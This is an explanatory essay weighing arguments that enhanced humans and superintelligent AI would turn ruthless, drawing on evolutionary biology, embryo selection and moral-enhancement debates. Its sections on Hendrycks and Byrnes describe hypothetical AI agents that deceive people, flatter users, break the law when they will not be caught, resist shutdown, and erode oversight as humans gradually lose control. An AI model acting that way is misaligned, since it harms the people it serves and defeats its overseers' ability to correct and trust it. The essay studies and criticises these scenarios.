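# Would enhanced humans and superintelligent AI become ruthless and self-interested?

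## The claim and the ideas behind it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human mind, body and lifespan. Most transhumanist writing is about the benefits, such as longer lives and sharper minds. But people have long worried about the character of the enhanced humans who would result, and they have the same worry about artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. They fear that both would treat ordinary humans much as a psychopath treats a victim, or an apex predator its prey, because evolution and competition reward selfishness.

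Enhancement means raising a person's abilities or changing their character. Parents might select embryos or edit their genes, and adults might take drugs or have surgeons put implants in their brains. David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes people who rewrite their own genomes as "organic robots" that modify their own source code. The most radical route is uploading, which Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes as freezing a brain, slicing and scanning it, reconstructing a map of its neurons and their connections, and running the result as a computer program. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double in days or less, while a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. A posthuman is a being descended or copied from humans but changed so much that it may no longer count as human.

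A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every domain. Most writers on the subject assume that it will be an AI system, though Pearce expects humans to become superintelligent by improving themselves. Unlike an AI system, an enhanced person starts with a brain shaped by natural selection, so an argument that works for one can easily fail for the other.

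### Four premises

The claim can sound like a single intuition, but it needs at least four premises:

Premise 1: Evolution by natural selection, and competition that works like it, favours selfishness.

Premise 2: A mind carries the marks of the process that made it.

Premise 3: Greater intelligence makes a selfish agent more effective.

Premise 4: Nothing along the way corrects the selfishness, whether upbringing, law, deliberate design or the agent's own reflection.

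Conclusion: Enhanced humans and superintelligent AI would be ruthless and self-interested.

Few people assert all four premises outright. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, came close in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019. He said that if AI systems were not programmed correctly, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. That condition leaves premise 4 open. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote his remark in *The Selfish Machine?* and then illustrate premise 2 with aliens. Any intelligent life elsewhere presumably evolved or was designed by beings that did, so it would not be surprising if it shared the human appetite for power. They report that optimists about AI think the analogy fails because no AI system descends from animals that competed for food and mates.

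Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend for enhanced humans than for AI. Anyone who argues that AI would be selfish has to identify another source of the selfishness, perhaps competition among AI systems or the human writing from which they learn. Premise 4 is in some ways harder to defend for enhanced humans, because a technology that can change a person's character could presumably make them kinder. The economist Ted Chu (2014) rejects the comparison with predators on similar grounds in *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?* In his view, an eagle is as confined to its small niche as the rabbit it hunts, whereas transhumans will evolve new values and motivations. This is a prediction, and the new values could be worse.

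Premise 3 seems the most likely of the four to be true. But intelligence makes generous agents more effective too, so the premise implies only that a selfish agent's selfishness would have larger consequences if the agent were more intelligent. The other premises have to establish that enhanced humans and superintelligent AI would be selfish.

### What the biology supports

The first premise rests on Darwin's theory of natural selection. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and a population evolves as long as all three hold. Individuals in the population differ from one another (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

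The conditions in the list don't require genes, or even living things. Lewontin points to experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced variants. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0, so the variant became more common. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will come to predominate. The conditions are general enough that Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, can apply them to competing AI systems.

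Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. A population of dogs meets all of them when a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. Selection in which humans decide which variants reproduce is domestication, and a population that reproduces outside human control is feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that this distinction greatly affects which traits result, though it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold.

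It might seem that natural selection could never produce an animal that helps others at its own expense. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, and a silent neighbour enjoys the warning for free. By simple accounting the callers should die out. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 why they need not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Altruism* sets out his reasoning. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives is often helping copies of itself. Such a gene spreads when

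rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. Costs and benefits are in units of expected offspring. For full siblings r is ½. Suppose that sharing food with a brother costs the sharer one offspring and gains the brother three. Then rB is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the gene for sharing spreads. If the brother gained only one and a half offspring, rB would be 0.75 and the gene would dwindle. For a cousin, with r at ⅛, the benefit would have to exceed eight offspring. Biologists use the term inclusive fitness for an organism's reproductive success together with its effect on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

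Altruism in the biological sense can evolve only where altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. The encyclopedia shows this with a small game. Two altruists who meet get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish individuals 12.5, so altruism disappears. If altruists meet only altruists and selfish individuals meet only each other, altruists get 11 and selfish individuals 5, so altruists take over. Kinship is the most common reason altruists meet each other more often than chance, but humans and machines aren't kin because they have no common ancestry.

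Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if they meet repeatedly and can recognise and refuse those who do not return favours. The biologist Robert Trivers developed this idea in 1971 and called it reciprocal altruism. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood to feed hungry companions, and are more likely to feed a bat that has recently shared with them.

### Four things people mean by "selfish"

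In the game above, "selfish" described a strategy that leaves more offspring, but in the conclusion of the argument about enhanced humans and AI it describes someone's character. The argument involves at least four ideas, and one can easily be true without the others.

*Psychological Egoism* (Joshua May, 2011) discusses Pam, who rescues a man called Jim from a burning office building. A self-interested agent puts its own survival, power or welfare before everyone else's. A self-interested colleague would have headed for the stairs instead, even if he wished Jim no harm.

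A ruthless agent, by contrast, harms others whenever this serves its goal, and the goal may be quite unselfish. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, imagines a machine with the objective that a human be happy. Pursued without restraint, that objective might lead the machine to drug the human by force. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

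Psychopathy is a human personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and disregard for rules. A swindler who befriends a widow, empties her account and feels no guilt would fit the description. Some researchers regard the pattern as an evolved strategy. The term is applied to machines by analogy. An essay on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with technological dangers, calls an AI without a conscience "a superhuman psychopath". The comparison captures the missing conscience, but a machine could lack a conscience without being inclined to manipulate people.

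Finally, a gene or trait is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it spreads at the expense of rivals, whatever the motives of its carrier. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, so genes that incline males to kill cubs become more common, whether or not the lions know or care about this effect.

The biology supports premise 1 only in this last sense, but the conclusion is about self-interest and ruthlessness. Using the word "selfish" for both hides the difference and makes the argument look stronger than it is. If good care helps children survive, parents who really love their children will probably look after them better than parents who only pretend to, and so pass on more genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that a "selfish" gene can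 spread by producing a person whose motives are not selfish at all. Such motives can even work against the genes behind them, as when couples adopt unrelated children instead of having their own.

Richard Dawkins, who made the phrase "selfish gene" famous with *The Selfish Gene* (1976), later admitted that he had blurred the distinction between selfish genes and selfish people. According to *Selfish Genes Also Must Cooperate*, in Scientific American, he conceded in the book's thirtieth anniversary edition that his phrase "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to mentally delete it.

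The same slippage appears in writing on AI. Hendrycks specifies that "selfish" refers to an AI system's behaviour and not to conscious intent, and he counts a system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless as often selfish in this sense. Yet his introduction describes selfish AI agents as having no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about motives. The distinction matters for prediction. If a system displaces workers because customers like it, that is no particular reason to expect it to lie to its owners or resist being switched off. The distinction may matter less for assessing harm, since behaviour that spreads at human expense does damage whatever the motive.

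Byrnes switches between two other senses. He first agrees that he expects a machine that lies and steals whenever this is "selfishly beneficial", but his argument is about ruthlessness in pursuit of any objective. The two may converge in practice, because survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal. That convergence needs a separate argument, which has nothing to do with evolution.

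### How a language model is made

Premise 2 is about the process that makes a mind, which for the AI systems now in wide use has two main stages. The first, called pretraining, starts with a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, and a huge body of text written mostly by humans. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the values to improve the prediction, over and over. To produce text, the program picks a token from its own predictions, adds it to the passage and repeats. Pretraining is imitative learning, in which a system learns to predict and reproduce what humans do or write. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to desired results. The model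 attempts a task, a human judge or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely in future. In reinforcement learning the model is no longer copying anyone, so it can acquire methods that no human would have used or wanted. Byrnes holds that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that imitation of mostly non-ruthless people explains why they are not ruthless by default. One reader of his post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the training, which would make his explanation less reassuring.

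### From Butler to the present dispute

The idea that machines evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. According to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after its publication and in 1862 wrote an anonymous dialogue about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life after plants and animals, in which usefulness to humans plays the part of natural selection. He traces the pocket watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, as a naturalist might trace a species, and concludes that people are creating their own successors.

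Butler's machines, however, are not ruthless. They feel no avarice or ambition, and he expects them to treat humans about as kindly as humans treat horses and dogs. He expects this because the machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build more of them. He admits that this dependence could end if machines ever reproduced by themselves. He closes by demanding the destruction of every machine, though it is unclear how seriously he means it. He later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

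Boudry and Friederich observe that many such predictions mistakenly treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Bostrom rejected that view in a 2004 paper, describing futures in which evolution keeps producing more complex and capable beings while everything people value disappears. Hendrycks then based the argument about AI on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

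The debate has produced five positions. Some people expect enhancement to make humans more ruthless, because they think humans are already selfish and enhancement would give them more power. Hendrycks argues that competition would favour selfish AI systems, and Bostrom raises a related possibility for posthumans without claiming that it will happen. Byrnes thinks that pursuing goals makes an agent ruthless by default, however the agent came into being. Others deny that an agent's values must mirror the process that built it, and Boudry and Friederich add that selection can produce meekness when people do the selecting, as it has in many breeds of dog. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), Pearce connects superintelligence with a godlike ability to take the perspective of others, and therefore with concern for them. His view opposes the orthogonality thesis,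 which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

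## The case that enhanced people would become more ruthless

Enhanced people would start with human brains, and some humans are already ruthless, so pessimists don't have to explain where the ruthlessness would come from. They have to show that enhancement would produce more ruthless people, give the existing ones more power, or convince decent people that the unenhanced matter less.

### What buyers would choose

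Suppose a clinic offers parents either a better memory or a kinder temperament for their future child. The child gets most of the benefit of a good memory, through better marks and later a higher salary, while much of the benefit of kindness goes to other people. Parents who care mainly about their own child's prospects therefore have a reason to buy the better memory. That reason gets stronger as other parents buy better memories, because universities and employers choose whoever ranks highest. These parents end up choosing memory over kindness even though none of them wants a callous child.

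In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) argues more broadly that transhumanism and advanced capitalism both treat things as instruments, and that this crowds out values such as inclusivity and plurality. He also observes that transhumanists write less about wellbeing than about lifespan and intelligence, which are easier to measure. Kindness is hard to measure too, so clinics couldn't easily advertise improvements in it.

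The market for sperm and embryos provides some evidence that enhanced people would become more ruthless. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, found that most sperm banks recorded donors' height, attractiveness and health but not callousness or sadism. Some embryo-screening services covered IQ, though none covered either trait. Althaus and Baumann argue that most parents want responsible, empathic and kind children, and that clinics would probably offer the tests if parents asked to pay for them. That seems right about parents, but armies and companies may want something different. They admit that a psychopathic or narcissistic manager can be useful to a firm in negotiations.

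Adults might also alter themselves. Guilt and empathy are often painful, and an ambitious trader or an exhausted soldier might be glad to have less of both. Any drug or edit that changes these feelings could presumably be made to strengthen or weaken them, so people pursuing David Pearce's plan to increase empathy would also learn how to reduce it. Those who removed their guilt might never reverse the change, because they wouldn't feel guilty about it and would have little reason to. But a person with a working conscience may refuse the treatment for that reason, and it is hard to guess how many would accept.

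The philosopher Thomas Douglas points out that the usual objections to enhancement depend on which trait people enhance. In *Moral Enhancement* he grants that people who raise their intelligence might out-compete others for jobs or discriminate against them. The objection is much weaker when people use the technology to improve their motives, for instance by weakening an impulse to violence. The pessimistic case therefore depends on which traits people would actually choose to enhance, or on side effects.

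### Traits that travel together

Side effects are likely because a single gene variant often influences several traits. Parents who select for one trait may therefore change another without meaning to. Geneticists describe the overlap with a genetic correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is positive if the variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. The expected side effect is

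shift in second trait = G × r × √h²

where G is the genetic gain in the first trait, in standard deviations of its genetic component, and r is the genetic correlation. The last term, h², is the heritability of the second trait, meaning the share of the variation among people that comes from genetic differences. The answer is in ordinary standard deviations of the second trait.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that parents select for intelligence and achieve a gain of one genetic standard deviation, that the genetic correlation between intelligence and ruthlessness is 0.3, and that ruthlessness has a heritability of 0.5. The average child then shifts towards ruthlessness by 1 × 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21 standard deviations. That is negligible for the average child, but it has a larger effect on how many children are extremely ruthless. If "dangerously ruthless" means above the level that only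 1% of people exceed today, and ruthlessness follows a bell curve, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above today's average. The shift raises the share of children above it from 1% to about 1.7%. If the correlation is −0.3 instead, the share falls to about 0.56%.

The sign of the correlation therefore matters, and it has been measured as negative. In 2022 the Broad Antisocial Behavior Consortium, an international group of geneticists, published an analysis of genetic data from more than 85,000 people. It estimated the genetic correlation of antisocial behaviour at −0.40 with intelligence and −0.46 with years of schooling. In the example, a correlation of −0.40 gives a shift of 0.28 standard deviations away from antisocial behaviour and lowers the share above the cut-off to about 0.45%. On this evidence, parents who selected for intelligence would also have slightly fewer antisocial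 children.

The negative correlation doesn't measure ruthlessness, though. Broad measures of antisocial behaviour include a lot of impulsive rule-breaking, which may account for much of the correlation, and a patient manipulator might hardly register on them. A common checklist for psychopathy has one part for cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another for impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first part and low on the second are probably the most dangerous, because they can plan and avoid getting caught. Genetic correlations also partly reflect the society in which researchers measure them. For example, variants that help a child at school may keep the child out of trouble only because they help at school. Parents might also select for traits other than intelligence, such as dominance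 or a taste for risk, where the correlation could well be positive.

### What embryo selection can do in 2026

The size of the side effect depends on the size of the gain, and embryo selection can now produce only gains well below 1. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have a handful of embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which parents can use to choose which embryo to implant. By 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering parents such scores for intelligence and other traits.

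Selection can't add anything that the parents don't already carry. Suppose a couple has five embryos and the score accounts for a tenth of the variation in intelligence across the population. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.7 IQ points among unrelated people and about 3.4 among siblings, who differ less. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the family mean, or about 4 points. A score that accounted for twice as much variation would give about 5.5 points. If intelligence has a heritability of 0.5, a gain of 1 in the formula would be about 11 points. For this couple, even the unfavourable correlation of 0.3 would raise the share of dangerously ruthless children only from 1% to about 1.2%.

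Larger changes would require other methods. Gene editing can alter an embryo directly, but intelligence and personality depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so editing a few would achieve little. Iterated embryo selection would compress many generations into a laboratory procedure. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. This still requires a reliable way to make eggs and sperm from human stem cells, a step biologists have managed in mice. The writer Gwern Branwen, whose forecasts Althaus and Baumann quote, expected that a well-funded project might be able to manufacture a whole human genome for $10–30 million by around 2035. If any of these methods works, the gains could be several times larger, and then even a modest correlation with ruthlessness would matter a lot.

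### Dark traits among powerful people

Althaus and Baumann worry about a small number of people with strong "dark" traits, who may be a bigger concern than the average enhanced person. Psychologists use the term for Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who they think showed several of these traits. Highly intelligent enhanced people would probably be over-represented in positions of influence, so a few sadists among them could do far more damage than the same number in the general population.

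The historical evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and unstable countries both produce atrocities and favour people willing to murder their rivals. Althaus and Baumann raise both problems and accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than personality. Still, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and killed far fewer people, so a dictator's character probably makes some difference.

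They propose selecting against the extremes. Parents who are going to choose among embryos anyway could avoid those with polygenic scores for dark traits above, say, the 99th percentile. This would hardly change the average, which they see as an advantage because very trusting people are easy to exploit and a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur. They don't advocate genetic enhancement, and they think a public campaign for this kind of selection would be premature. A government could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness under the label of "antisocial tendencies".

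Suppose that a dark trait has a heritability of 0.5, the top of the 30–50% range that Althaus and Baumann give for personality in general, and that a genetic score captures all of the genetic variation. If every parent avoided embryos in the top 1% of scores, this would prevent only about 27% of the people who would otherwise be in the top 1% for the trait. The rest come from embryos with less extreme scores, through upbringing and chance. With a score that accounts for 5% of the variation in the trait, which would be good for a personality trait, the figure is about 4%. At that strength, the proposal seems harmless enough but would offer little protection.

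Uploading could make the danger depend on a handful of people. If the first uploads could copy themselves and worked faster than biological humans, their character might spread through an entire economy. Althaus and Baumann therefore want careful screening of the candidates. This ought to be easier than screening embryos, because an adult has a past that investigators can examine. But clever manipulators lie on questionnaires and charm their former colleagues, and nobody yet has a reliable test that can't be faked. Even a perfect test would screen only the first uploads, and competition among their copies could still favour the more ruthless ones.

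### More power with the same character

Suppose that enhancement left everyone's character exactly as it is. It could still be dangerous, according to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, where they defend an argument that they first published in 2008. They believe that human moral psychology is adapted to small groups with simple tools. Now a few states can destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power this century through biological weapons and other technologies. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims, which in brief are:

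1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets small groups or even individuals harm millions.
3. In a population as large as humanity, some people will want to do this unless moral enhancement is extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still until effective moral enhancement arrives.

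The moral enhancement they have in mind would use genetic or other biological means, alongside education, to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. If it were ever safe and effective, they would make it compulsory.

Harris calls the first claim "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had cited the student who shot 32 people dead within minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and had said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is taken away but stays up only if nearly all the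 cards stay in place. A killer deprives the victim of an entire future, while a rescuer secures only one of the many things that future depends on.

I think they win this exchange, or at least the part of it about single individuals.

Organised groups can save lives on a scale that few killers could match, as vaccination programmes have done. But Persson and Savulescu note that the campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a coordinated release of the virus in every major airport would cause a global epidemic much more quickly.

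One of Harris's better objections is that carelessness and stupidity can cause catastrophes just as malice can, and moral enhancement does not make well-meaning people less foolish. Persson and Savulescu concede this and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient. Another is that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would leave people dying of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Persson and Savulescu reply that they do not recommend waiting; they want to pursue both at once. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend Harris's objection, arguing that delaying cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement.

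Another difficulty is that moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone, and the people who most need it would be the most likely to avoid it. If one person in ten million had both the means and the wish to cause a global catastrophe, there would be 800 such people in a population of eight billion. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, a catastrophe would be almost certain within the year. If moral enhancement removed the wish from 90% of them, the remaining 80 would still bring the annual risk to about 55%. If it worked on 99%, the risk would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Persson and Savulescu want the treatment to be compulsory and why Harris doubts that it could ever work well enough.

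Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that very good people already find some acts psychologically impossible, and that nobody thinks them less free. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they defend a more extreme thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. Robert Sparrow objects in *Better living through chemistry* that such a machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened, because someone else would hold power over them. He adds that any technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

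Whoever is right about freedom, the argument implies that enhancement would let the same number of ruthless people do more harm, not that it would make anyone more ruthless. Harris even expects cognitive enhancement to improve behaviour somewhat. He argues that prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs, which education and clear thinking can correct.

### Would enhanced people count for more?

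Most people who eat meat believe that animals matter less than humans do, and they aren't psychopaths. Enhanced people might similarly come to believe that unenhanced people matter less than they do. Philosophers discuss this possibility in terms of moral status, which is how much a being counts morally, in its own right, compared with others.

Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status above that of an ordinary person. Nicholas Agar (2012) sets out Buchanan's reasoning and then disputes it in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* On Buchanan's view, personhood is a threshold that a being meets if it can reason about what to do, answer for its conduct and hold others to account. Some people reason much better than others, but nobody thinks they have a stronger right to life. Someone who reasoned a hundred times better would be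 an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else.

Jeff McMahan thinks a higher status is at least conceivable, because protection against being killed comes in degrees. Many people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few innocent workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. On this view, saving enough lives would justify killing an innocent person. McMahan can imagine a being so valuable that saving 1,000 ordinary people would not justify killing it, even if saving that many would justify killing an ordinary innocent person.

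Agar goes further and argues that such beings, whom he calls post-persons, are probably possible. He compares moral status to the classes in a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary widely in ability but all get the same lessons, until one improves enough to move up to the advanced class. Humans might all be in the intermediate class. Philosophers already recognise three levels, for rocks, sentient animals and persons, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if there were no fourth. Agar says nobody can describe the fourth level, because anyone who properly understood the reasoning it requires would already belong to it. He concludes that humans should defer to enhanced beings on the question, much as a mathematics student defers to a better mathematician.

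Three levels are very few to support such a large conclusion, and one of them is the zero level of rocks. The advice to defer is also hard to accept, because post-persons would gain a great deal if humans believed in them, whereas a mathematician gains nothing when a student believes a theorem. Agar specifies that the enhanced beings must be sincere, but this doesn't help much, because slave owners could be sincere too.

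Agar's account of what would follow is more persuasive. McMahan discussed emergencies, which are rare. Agar is more concerned with what he calls supreme opportunities, where a higher being can gain a large benefit by sacrificing a lower one. Humans take such opportunities all the time. Researchers give monkeys painful and lethal diseases to find treatments for humans, and no hospital would give the resulting treatment to a monkey with Parkinson's disease before a human patient. If post-persons fell ill, ordinary humans, as their closest relatives, would make the best experimental subjects. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. Ingmar Persson, who agrees that they are possible, complains in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) that this conclusion favours ordinary people.

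The harm could also be milder. Adults run political systems that young children can't understand and aren't allowed to vote in. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that "superenhanced" beings would similarly be entitled to introduce institutions too sophisticated for ordinary adults to take part in.

Agar's post-persons are not ruthless, because he stipulates that they treat humans exactly as humans deserve, though a person they operated on by force might see no difference. Whether Buchanan or Agar is right about moral status also matters little for predicting behaviour. Enhanced people could act on a belief in their own superiority even if it were false, and they would probably find it convenient. This seems a more plausible route to cruelty than the genetic one, because enhanced people would only have to stop feeling guilt and empathy towards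 unenhanced people, not lose the capacity for those feelings.

### Whether posthumans would keep human instincts

Chu thinks that these fears project human instincts onto beings that would have no use for them. He argues that killing evolved as a way to remove rivals for food and mates in a shared territory. He appeals to Gause's law, the ecological principle that competition is fiercest between species with identical needs. Posthumans designed for the deep ocean or outer space would need different things from humans and would have little reason to fight them. They would not be short of energy either, since the sunlight that reaches the upper atmosphere in an hour matches the energy humanity consumes in a year. He expects that designs that did copy human instincts would fare badly in a more complex world.

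Gause's law is less reassuring about the near future, because the first enhanced people would live in the same cities as everyone else and apply for the same jobs. They would be the closest competitors ordinary humans have ever had. Chu notes that early *Homo sapiens* wiped out all its close relatives except the great apes, which survived in jungles that humans couldn't reach. Distant posthumans might also be dangerous. Agar cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will eventually turn all matter and energy, including human bodies, into material for thought. Chu's argument is also stronger for robots, whose designers can leave out the old instincts, than for enhanced people, who would be born with them and would have to want to give them up.

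## The case that competition would select selfish machines and posthumans

Engineers can build machines without a hunting animal's instincts, but competition between machines might produce something similar without anyone intending it. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to keep the AI systems that serve them best and discard the rest. After enough rounds of this, he argues, the most influential systems would deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. His argument depends on the claims that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development and that it produces selfish behaviour except under special conditions, which he thinks would not hold between humans and machines.

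### How AI systems could evolve

AI systems seem to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They vary because users have different needs, and an army, a bank and a games studio would each adapt a general-purpose system differently. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate whatever worked for a rival. Some systems spread further than others because customers drop poor products. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread even to its main rival, without any biological reproduction.

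Many traits that spread this way would be welcome, such as accuracy and low cost. But a system can also win customers by merely seeming useful, for instance by telling people what they already believe. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled with a company's daily work that switching it off would cause chaos. The company is more likely to switch off the first. Systems that are hard to remove would therefore become more common, even if none of them wanted to survive.

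In his most important example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options, plus illegal ones, and would behave differently only when breaking the law was profitable. If an illegal shortcut saved $1 million and carried a 5% risk of a $10 million fine, the expected penalty would be $500,000, and the rival's agent would come out ahead on average. With a $30 million fine, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million, and the shortcut would lose money on average.

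The advantage of weak constraints therefore depends on enforcement. Hendrycks recognises this when he describes agents that break the law only if the fines do not exceed the profits. The advantage also depends on trust. A bank might pay more for an agent that it knew would never cheat, because an agent willing to cheat the tax authorities might also cheat the bank.

Given time, a small advantage in reproduction would be enough for agents with weak constraints to outnumber the others. If they started as 1% of the total and multiplied 5% faster than the others in each generation, they would make up half the total after about 94 generations. For humans, that would take more than two thousand years. For AIs, it would take an hour or two if several generations fitted into a few minutes, as Hendrycks thinks possible.

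Hendrycks expects humans to lose control gradually. Staff check an AI agent's work carefully at first. After months without an error, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. It then gives the agent vaguer instructions, a bank account and perhaps the authority to hire and fire, because its competitors have done the same. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks contrasts IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later programs. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The later programs taught themselves and could do much more, but their developers understood them less well. This suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence of growing selfishness, since an opaque system can still be docile.

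### Why kinship and favours would not protect people

Animals evolve altruism too, so Hendrycks has to explain why machines would not evolve it towards humans. Kinship would not produce it, because humans and AI systems have no common ancestry, so their relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule) is zero. (Hendrycks states the rule backwards, but his conclusion is right.) He observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and would not like AI systems to treat them as people treat cows. But copies of the same AI system are at least as alike as identical twins, so kinship would tend to make them favour each other.

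Reciprocity fails for a different reason. People return favours to other people but seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer. Once AI systems could do everything better than humans, humans would likewise have little to offer them. Competition between groups might make things worse. It can favour groups whose members help each other, but chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop are vicious towards neighbouring troops. If humans added nothing to a team of AI systems, teams without humans would outcompete teams that included them.

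These arguments describe a time when humans have nothing left to trade, and are much weaker before then. An AI system that depends on people for electricity, chips and customers has a lot to lose by alienating them, which is roughly why Butler expected his machines to be kind. Hendrycks also sees more hope in protections that people could build deliberately, such as well-designed incentives, an artificial conscience, and institutions in which the weak band together against bullies. He doubts that any of them would be enough alone.

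### Posthumans who lose what they value

Bostrom described a related danger for uploads almost twenty years earlier. In his scenario, posthumans become efficient rather than cruel, and lose most of what made their lives worth living.

Human desires are badly adapted to modern conditions, in the sense that most people don't try to have as many children as they can. Bostrom notes that if they did, men would donate as much sperm as possible to sperm banks. Because of this, and because children take years to grow up, economies have been able to grow faster than populations, and average incomes have risen. Uploads could multiply much faster. One upload whose copies doubled every week would have more than a billion copies after thirty weeks, while an economy growing at 3% a year would have grown by less than 2%. Even if most uploads didn't want to copy themselves, the few who did would soon outnumber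 the rest. Competition for computers would then push incomes down towards the cost of running a mind, and an upload that spent much of its time on anything except work could not afford to keep running.

Bostrom imagines uploads who hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and cheaper competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and play for endless drudgery, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

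Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive because of their usefulness as signals. A good joke may advertise its teller's qualities, as a peacock's tail advertises its owner's health. But much of this display serves to attract mates, whom uploads would not need. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches.

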